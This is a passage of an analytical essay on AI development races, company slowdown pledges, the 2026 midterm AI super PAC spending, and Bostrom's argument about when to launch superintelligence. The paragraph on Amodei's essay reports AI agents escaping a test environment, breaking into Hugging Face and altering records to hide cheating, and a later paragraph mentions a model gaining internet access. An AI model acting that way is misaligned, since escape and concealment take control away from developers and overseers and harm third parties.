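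Gan explains the difference by asking how much another month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.25 percentage points, which just makes up for getting the profits later. A racing company requires 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 again makes up for the later profits, and another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds. The remaining 7.5 comes from competition for the prize. Under a common rule, that competition gives no reason to hurry, because somebody wins the prize however late everyone finishes.

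When one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is worthwhile, but it is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. Adding competitors speeds up development and raises the risk. Two companies would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance. Breaking up large AI companies could therefore conflict with slowing them down, although this result depends on Gan's assumption that each new company brings its own full supply of compute.

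The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on research, then adjusts the strength of competition until the model reproduces that share. His results therefore show how strong competition would have to be to explain the present pace, and what would follow if it were that strong, but they can't show that competition is responsible for that pace.

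Some of the conclusions hold when the inputs change. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 4%, a reduction of 21 points compared with 69 in the original case. But if the chance at full speed is below about 12%, companies don't choose the assumed research share, however strong the contest between them. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, but these are estimates of the overall risk, which should be lower than the risk at full speed. All the conclusions also depend on safety research reducing the risk, because if researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only prolong the danger. Gan sets the productivity of that research so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% comes from the same scenario, where it is a judgement about a different policy, a government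 cap on the risk that outside assessors estimate for each company. Gan assumes that it also applies to a pause.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. In his model, companies choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't react when a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can react, and voluntary pacing is possible if the hazard is high enough and rivals can see what is going on. Neither model includes a company that slows down because its leaders or staff think racing is wrong.

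### How people behaved in a small race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. Participants played in pairs as companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who went further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

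Unsafe choices increased the risk of a setback that would wipe out the winner's earnings. For someone who always chose unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but both groups chose unsafe 56% of the time. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did so 64% of the time. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

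The size of the prize may explain much of why the level of risk made little difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who always played safe, a player who also always played safe would finish with 59 points. A single unsafe choice would win the race outright and add at most a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected total of about 99 points even in the highest-risk group.

The odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. This was the clearest pattern, but it came from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance. Evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Trailing players were more inclined to choose unsafe mainly when both players had just chosen safe, and this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. In a simpler version, the players in front chose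 unsafe slightly more often.

People copied a rival's risky move, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone. AI models don't seem to be good substitutes for human players in such research. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game. They found that each model responded to its rivals differently, and that a model could recite the rules well but still fail to track the race.

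### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Amodei were among those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 employees' letter on the means to slow AI, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog. The letter didn't commit anyone to slow down, so a company could support it without losing ground to its rivals.

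On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that progress in capabilities had to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI's contribution to its own improvement had accelerated sharply since the summer. Second, in July more than 1,200 AI agents had escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The agents divided up the work on a message board and altered records to hide their cheating. Amodei said similar incidents had happened at several leading companies, including his own. The fullest summary of the essay is in Chinese, in *AI三大死敌罕见联手* ("AI's three sworn enemies in a rare alliance") (凤凰网, 2026).

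Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, on the same terms as employees. He called for worldwide coordination and asked governments to give companies legal protection to coordinate on safety standards, since competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing on limits. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that Amodei was right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about the pace and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

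Leaders would behave this way if they believed they were in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where they race but wish everyone would slow down. They would also behave this way if they wanted credit for caution and expected nothing to come of it. Their conduct is better evidence than their statements. Evaluators with the same access as employees could make hidden progress visible, which the model requires, but only if they are allowed to tell rivals or the public what they find.

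OpenAI has paused work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). These pauses, like Anthropic's six-week delay, show that a company can stop without a law and without waiting for its competitors. They also did little harm to the companies' competitive positions. In Gan's model, a month's head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8%, so an 11-day pause would worsen them by about 3%, while a year's pause would more than halve them.

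Companies have also made their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is reasonable for one company, but if every developer adopted the same rule, a release by the least careful one could lead all the others to relax their requirements too.

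The US government responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
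- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. It says only that turning the measures into law may make sense at some point.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. The accord's audits could still make development safer by pushing companies to do more safety work. But in his model, if all three companies raise the safety share of their compute from 5% to 25%, they also race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on research, it would fall to 4%. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish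 their audit results, so it does little to reassure companies about each other.

On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a personal assistant and other products designed to act more independently. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Sacks treated the accord as a success. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", and in November he proposed legislation. So by the end of September the leading developers had publicly agreed that they were going too fast but had not accepted any obligation to slow down.

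### Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

A main argument against a slowdown is that American law cannot bind Chinese developers. Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches people at most mental work. Some people who want a slower pace also worry about foreign competition. Amodei, for example, has warned of authoritarian governments building stronger models than American ones, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

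The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more careful case for racing in 2024. He argued that a large American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it for safety work at the most dangerous stage and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this plan works only if the United States wins, China lets it win without attacking first, and the US government then uses its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control very capable systems, and if nobody can control the winning system, it doesn't matter much which country built it.

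They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and conduct don't suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit if politicians believe the story. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

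This is a good reply to the claim that China will stop at nothing to build superintelligence first, but a weaker one to the simpler worry that Chinese companies will catch up. They could do that without a national plan for superintelligence, just by improving their products while American companies wait, and they were already narrowing the gap in 2026. Rendall and colleagues also accept that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold, so a belief that began partly as rhetoric could come true.

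How much ground the United States would lose by slowing down also depends on how Chinese developers make progress. Slower American progress would slow them too if they depend heavily on American models for training, as US agencies allege, but not if they advance mainly through their own efficiency gains. The evidence suggests some of both, so China would probably gain on the United States during a slowdown, but by less than the full length of the delay.

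Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, more intense rivalry would give the two countries more reason to agree to slow down, but neither would have more reason to slow down alone. Suppose a rival's progress hurts a country almost as much as its own progress helps, so that β rises from 0.3 to 0.45 while α stays at 0.5. The hazard at which both sides would be better off slowing down together falls from 0.1 to 0.025, because most of what each gains by racing cancels out the other's gains. The hazard at which one side would slow down alone stays at 0.25. With a hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 0.3, the longest delay in detecting secret cheating that an agreement could survive rises from about 1.8 years to about 2.5. The agreement would be somewhat sturdier, but it would still depend on each country being able to check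 what the other was doing.

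## How investment and campaign money press on governments

A shared rule on AI development could reduce the spending that investors now expect, so a government considering one has to think about the economy as well as China. Cloud companies, chip makers and power suppliers are counting on commitments like the $800 billion Anthropic has promised for compute. Officials may avoid a rule because they fear how investors would react. Companies may also spend money to influence who holds office.

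### Power without lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described the pressure from investment, which political scientists call structural power, in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to employ. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can't easily order the company to invest. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear, so officials drop measures that might frighten investors, often before anyone has complained. Lindblom later compared the market to a prison because the punishment for an unwelcome reform is automatic. Each company cuts back for its own reasons, and nobody has to conspire.

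AI companies now spend enough to have a good deal of influence over governments. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $650 billion in capital spending that year, mostly on data centres and their equipment, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure is about 2% of US GDP, although some of the construction is abroad and some isn't for AI.

Spending adds to economic growth only if it rises from one year to the next. The planned increase of $240 billion was about 0.8% of GDP, in an economy that usually grows by 2% to 3% a year. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, and much of the equipment comes from Asia. If half the increase went on imports, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US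 growth in the first half of 2025, but his figure doesn't subtract imports and includes a lot of software and hardware that has little to do with AI. Even on the lower estimate of 0.4 points, a government that persuaded companies to hold their spending steady would give up perhaps a sixth of a normal year's growth.

The stock market is even more exposed. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index at the start of 2026. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* points out that any voter who owns their shares, even through an index fund, has gained from the boom.

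Some officials openly reason as Lindblom predicted. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited a report that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. He also had other reasons to oppose strict rules, so it is hard to tell how much the economic worry influenced him. The effects of structural power are generally hard to measure, because it works mostly by discouraging people from proposing rules in the first place.

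A government's power over companies also depends on whether they can leave. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke (2014) compared the bank rescues of 2008 in the United States and Britain. The US government made its largest banks accept public capital, including healthy ones that didn't want it, because they couldn't risk antagonising American regulators. HSBC, which earned most of its money outside Britain, could refuse the British government's offer. American AI developers look more like the American banks, since they depend on American customers, finance and chip designers, and they can't move a data centre once it is built, though they can threaten to build the next one elsewhere.

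Fear of investors better explains why there is no cap on the computation used in training than why there is no 60-day wait before a new model helps with research. A wait wouldn't idle any chips, because the developer could use them to serve customers or run its older model, whereas a cap would reduce demand for chips much more directly.

### What the November sell-off can show

On 5 November 2026, two days after an election that gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) puts the technology sell-off in the days after the vote at $2.5 trillion and treats it as a response to the new political landscape. If so, it would be a clear case of structural power, with investors punishing a choice that voters had just made.

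But investors had other reasons to sell. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), reported worries about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would ever pay off, and whether a Democratic Congress would slow data centre construction. The decline had also started earlier. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026) reported that the index ended that day about 12% below its October record. It must have started the day about 7% below the record, so more than half of the fall came before that day, though some of that earlier fall may have happened on the day after the vote.

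Share prices also respond only to the part of an event that investors didn't expect. If investors had thought a Democratic victory 80% likely, most of its effect would already have been in prices before the vote. For the result alone to cause a 5.5% fall, they would have to believe that a Democratic Congress makes the companies in the index worth about 22% less than a Republican one would. If they had thought victory only 50% likely, the implied loss is about 10%. Both are very large effects for a Congress that still faces a president opposed to strict AI rules, which suggests that the other worries caused much of the fall.

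If investors left because they feared regulation, politicians could try to win them back by promising not to regulate. But politicians have nothing comparable to offer if investors left because AI companies earn too little for what they spend.

Economists have estimated that American households spend about three cents less a year for every dollar of stock-market wealth they lose. A loss of $2.5 trillion would reduce spending by up to about $80 billion, or a quarter of one per cent of GDP. Politicians would notice that, but it's well short of a recession. A falling market could still protect AI companies from rules, even if the fear of rules had little to do with the fall. David Vogel found in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), his history of American business lobbying, that business lost many fights over regulation in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when voters took prosperity for granted, and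 recovered its influence once the economy weakened.

So far there is no sign of a retreat. Smith thinks the election could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight. But the new Congress doesn't meet until January, and how legislators act then will be much better evidence of structural power than one week's fall in the Nasdaq.

### How super PACs work

Companies can pay lobbyists to talk to officials between elections, rather than relying on officials' fears. In 2025, the last full year on record, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Campaign spending can also change who holds office, and American law limits it far less than many people assume.

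A person could give a congressional candidate at most $3,500 for each election in the 2026 cycle, and a company can't give a candidate anything from its own funds. But since two court decisions in 2010, people and companies have been able to give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a political committee that spends money on elections. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) explains that a super PAC can't coordinate directly with the campaigns it supports. It has to disclose its donors, but these can include nonprofits that keep their own donors secret.

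The cryptocurrency industry showed in 2024 what a single industry could do with campaign money. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who chaired the banking committee and distrusted crypto. Brown lost, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake took credit almost at once and claimed to have won 91% of its races that year. In July 2025 Congress passed the industry's first major law, on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar), with many Democratic votes.

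It is doubtful that Fairshake's spending caused Brown's defeat. He lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven, so he did much better than his party's presidential candidate. But the possibility that Fairshake would spend $40 million against them was reason enough for legislators to be careful, and if they were careful, it never had to spend the money. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

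### Leading the Future and Public First

AI investors openly copied this model. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 and shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in writer Molly White's campaign-finance tracker. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Its main goal is a single federal framework for AI that would preempt, or override, stricter state laws.

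Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that the network announced it had raised more than $140 million. White's tracker shows about $81 million in federal filings. Both numbers may be right, because the announcement also covered affiliates, including a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors and a committee for state elections in Florida. Some spending is also hard to trace. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had routed more than 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence.

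Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and supports stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run it, and like Leading the Future it has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, which said by the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money.

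*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections. Public First Action gave about $15 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Anthropic's restriction is weaker than it sounds, because a nonprofit that can pay its other costs with restricted money has more unrestricted money left for campaigns. Outsiders can't check where that unrestricted money came from.

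Other groups also spent money on both sides of the fight over AI regulation. Meta put $45 million into a super PAC that fights state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. In one race, the two sides spent more than $20 million against each other.

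### One primary in Manhattan

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, where the Democratic primary in June effectively decides the winner. He was the main candidate that Leading the Future opposed and that Public First supported.

Published totals for the spending on Bores range from $21 million to $27 million.

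| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge, two main networks | Not separated | Not separated | $21.3 million |
| Transformer, two main networks, filings to 1 December | $15.0 million | $8.2 million | $23.2 million |
| Fortune, all AI super PACs | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |

The sources barely disagree about the money spent against him, which all came from Think Big and totals $8.16 million on Transformer's *Think Big* page. The first two totals differ because the sources report different amounts spent supporting him. Citation Needed's *Public First* page showed $13.2 million in October, and adding Think Big's spending to that nearly gives Sledge's total. Transformer now shows $15.03 million. It replaces old filings with amended ones, so late or corrected reports probably account for the extra $1.8 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI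 waged a $27 million proxy war*, also counted smaller groups. The largest were Larsen's $3.5 million operation and Dream NYC, which had spent $1.67 million by 10 June and whose main disclosed donor worked at Anthropic. The best estimate is therefore about $23 million from the two networks and up to $28 million from everyone in the AI fight.

Filings also show when the groups spent their money. By 9 June, two weeks before the vote, Think Big had reported spending $6.47 million in the district, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows only $3.90 million by the same date. The PAC spent roughly three-quarters of its total after that, when many voters had already seen months of attacks.

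Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher was the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and favoured a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

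If Leading the Future wanted fewer supporters of AI regulation in Congress, it gained nothing, and it never spent money against Lasher. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these campaigns are partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who takes the lead on regulation without consulting the industry can expect to become a target, while one who only votes for it can't be worth spending $8 million on. On this reading, the spending worked if even a few legislators elsewhere decided not to sponsor a bill. Nobody has counted those legislators, and there is no obvious way to do so.

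### What the money won in November

After New York, the industry spent more cautiously. Sledge's analysis, published five days before the general election, found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million, according to a summary of the analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

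Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, using White's tracker, that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. The most they spent on a candidate in a competitive general election was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. That was 6% of the total, though part of it paid for her primary runoff. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

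Most other competitive races went the same way. These are some of the results collected by Stan and by White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from a group favouring regulation | Buckhout lost |
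| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Marques (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Evans (Republican), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Ricketts (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

Money from Public First didn't protect Republicans any better than money from Leading the Future, which suggests that neither network had much effect on the results. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that candidates with other rich backers also lost, including Elon Musk's choice in Texas and the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy, who was running for governor of Ohio.

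A super PAC can advertise a high success rate even after a bad election night, because it chooses which candidates to back. Suppose it backs 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and five who each have an even chance. If its money has no effect, it can still expect 21.5 wins out of 25, or 86%. The success rate reveals almost nothing about the more useful measure, which is how many more races its candidates won than they would have won without its money.

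A Fairshake spokesman claimed that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White separated the races by how close they were expected to be, and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were the clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to supporting candidates who lost.

The same caution applies to its critics. A 10–8 record in close races doesn't prove that the money had no effect, since super PACs may spend where their candidates are already in trouble, and a candidate who lost by three points might otherwise have lost by five. The money spent in safe seats wasn't all wasted either. A member of Congress who was going to win anyway may still remember who helped, and a donor who wants access to the next Congress has good reason to support candidates who are certain to win.

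### Whether the spending backfired

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually gets its way when voters aren't paying attention. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The rules were technical, few voters cared about them, and politicians deferred to managers who knew the subject. Once an issue becomes salient, meaning that it affects how people vote, expertise and access count for less, because a politician who sides with business can lose votes. This happened with executive pay when it became a public scandal.

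If Culpepper is right, a company that wants to avoid regulation should try to influence politics without attracting attention. Some of Leading the Future's early advertising fits this advice. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination.

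The campaign against Bores backfired, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* also reports that Leading the Future didn't celebrate his defeat when asked about it. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

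Both men have an interest in saying the attacks backfired. Groups on Bores's side also spent about twice as much as his opponents, which alone would have made him better known. But some of that spending was a reaction to the attacks. Larsen said he created his super PAC because they disgusted him. The claim of a backfire is therefore fairly convincing in this race.

It is less convincing for the country as a whole. Sledge's sources attribute the public's hostility mainly to data centres and the threat to jobs, which would have angered people even without a super PAC. In a Blue Rose Research survey, AI rose faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39 in importance. By Culpepper's standard, data centres have become loud politics, while rules for training models are still fairly quiet.

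Leading the Future seems to have drawn some lesson, since it concentrated on safe seats in the autumn. Sledge's interviewees think it had noticed how unpopular AI was. It may also have been following Fairshake's example of backing likely winners. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network's new super PAC, Building the Future, is evidence against a planned return to quiet politics, because in mid-October it began running advertisements for candidates who support data centres, a very conspicuous position.

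An industry that loses elections can still get the rules it wants afterwards. Legislators have to decide which models a law covers, what counts as a serious incident and which state laws survive, and few voters will follow those arguments. Leading the Future finished the election cycle with just over $20 million, nearly seven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

### Two accusations of regulatory capture

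Regulatory capture is the bending of rules in favour of the firms they should restrain. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving it. An accuser has to show what the public interest requires, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused that shift. Showing that a company would benefit from a rule isn't enough.

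In the AI debate, each camp accuses the other of capture. Critics of Leading the Future say its donors want to block rules that would cost them money. In a statement quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, the network replies that it supports a national framework and that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong." One strict federal law could protect people better than a patchwork of state laws, so preempting state laws isn't capture in itself. It would be capture if the industry obtained a weak federal law whose main effect was to cancel stronger state ones. To avoid that outcome, Public First accepts federal regulation but wants state laws to stay in force until the federal rules are robust.

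Sacks makes the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. White's tracker cites critics who likewise suspect that Anthropic is promoting policies that would help its business. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who made the moral case for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays and the bootleggers who profited from those laws.

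How much a rule would protect Anthropic from competition depends on whom it covers. If testing and paperwork added $10 million to a $500 million training project, a newcomer's costs would rise by 2%, which is unlikely to determine whether it could compete. The same $10 million would bankrupt a start-up that had $5 million and wanted to adapt an existing model. OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's closest rivals, could pay as easily as Anthropic could. Anthropic may well have a commercial motive, but a rule that suits it could still benefit the public.

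Blocking a law in Congress is easier than passing one, and this helps each network on a different issue. A new federal limit on AI companies needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and its opponents can stop it at any one of these stages. Leading the Future could lose nearly every close race and still prevent such a law. But preemption also requires an act of Congress, and Public First has the advantage there because state laws stay in force if Congress does nothing. The country currently has both a slow Congress and a patchwork of state rules, and Rogelberg similarly said after the New York primary that the first helps Leading the Future and the second helps Anthropic.

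## The moral argument that delay costs lives

Few voters would oppose a limit on AI just because it reduced a company's profits. More might oppose one if they thought people would die waiting for cures that AI could have found sooner. The argument has four steps:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI would prevent many of these deaths.
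3. Slowing AI development postpones that benefit.
4. So those who slow AI are responsible for the people who die in the meantime.

The number of deaths is about right, though accidents and violence cause roughly 8% of them. How much sooner cures would arrive if AI developed faster depends on laboratories and clinical trials. Even if they would arrive much sooner, that wouldn't establish the conclusion, because the argument also assumes that faster AI won't kill more people than it saves and that delaying a rescue is as bad as killing.

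Marc Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's largest donors, makes both assumptions. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder." He dismissed talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) as part of a campaign to demoralise society.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He has a personal reason to care about speed, since his father died of an illness that became mostly curable within a few years of his death. Yet in 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, so a person can believe that delay leads to deaths without thinking every delay is wrong.

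Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped persuade many people that AI could cause human extinction, makes the most careful version of this argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he accepts that launching a superintelligent system could kill everyone, and asks how much risk would be worth taking.

### A gamble that lengthens life on average

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will probably die within months without surgery. The patient might die on the operating table or live for many more years. Bostrom counts only benefits and harms to people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

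He takes the average person to have about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence cured ageing, he supposes, everyone would face a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. At that constant risk, people live for 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. Suppose a launch kills everyone at once with probability *x* and otherwise succeeds. It raises life expectancy if

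(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom told a commenter he had picked somewhat arbitrarily. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. The break-even risk also falls if people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years about 18, so the break-even risk is 44%. If extra years also become somewhat less valuable as life gets longer, at the rate Bostrom takes from health economics, it drops to about 35%. That is still an enormous risk, but a person who cared only about their own lifespan and accepted the 1,400-year figure could rationally take it.

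### How long to wait for a safer launch

A launch could be delayed instead of abandoned. Safety researchers could use the time to make it less dangerous, although people would die while they worked. To weigh the reduced danger against those deaths, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years, and that safety work reduces the risk of disaster by a fixed percentage each year.

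Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of two points. The gain and the loss are about equal, so there is little reason to wait. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year gains five points and loses only about 1.25. If the risk is 5%, waiting gains half a point and loses nearly 2.4, so launching at once is better.

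Write *m₀* for the yearly death rate before the launch, *m₁* for the rate after it, and *r* for the rate at which the risk declines (0.105 when safety work removes 10% a year). The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*) = (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 19%.

The first row below gives Bostrom's results for this rate of safety progress, and the other rows add assumptions one at a time. Each percentage is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.

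| Assumptions | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | Launch now | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years | 17.8 years |
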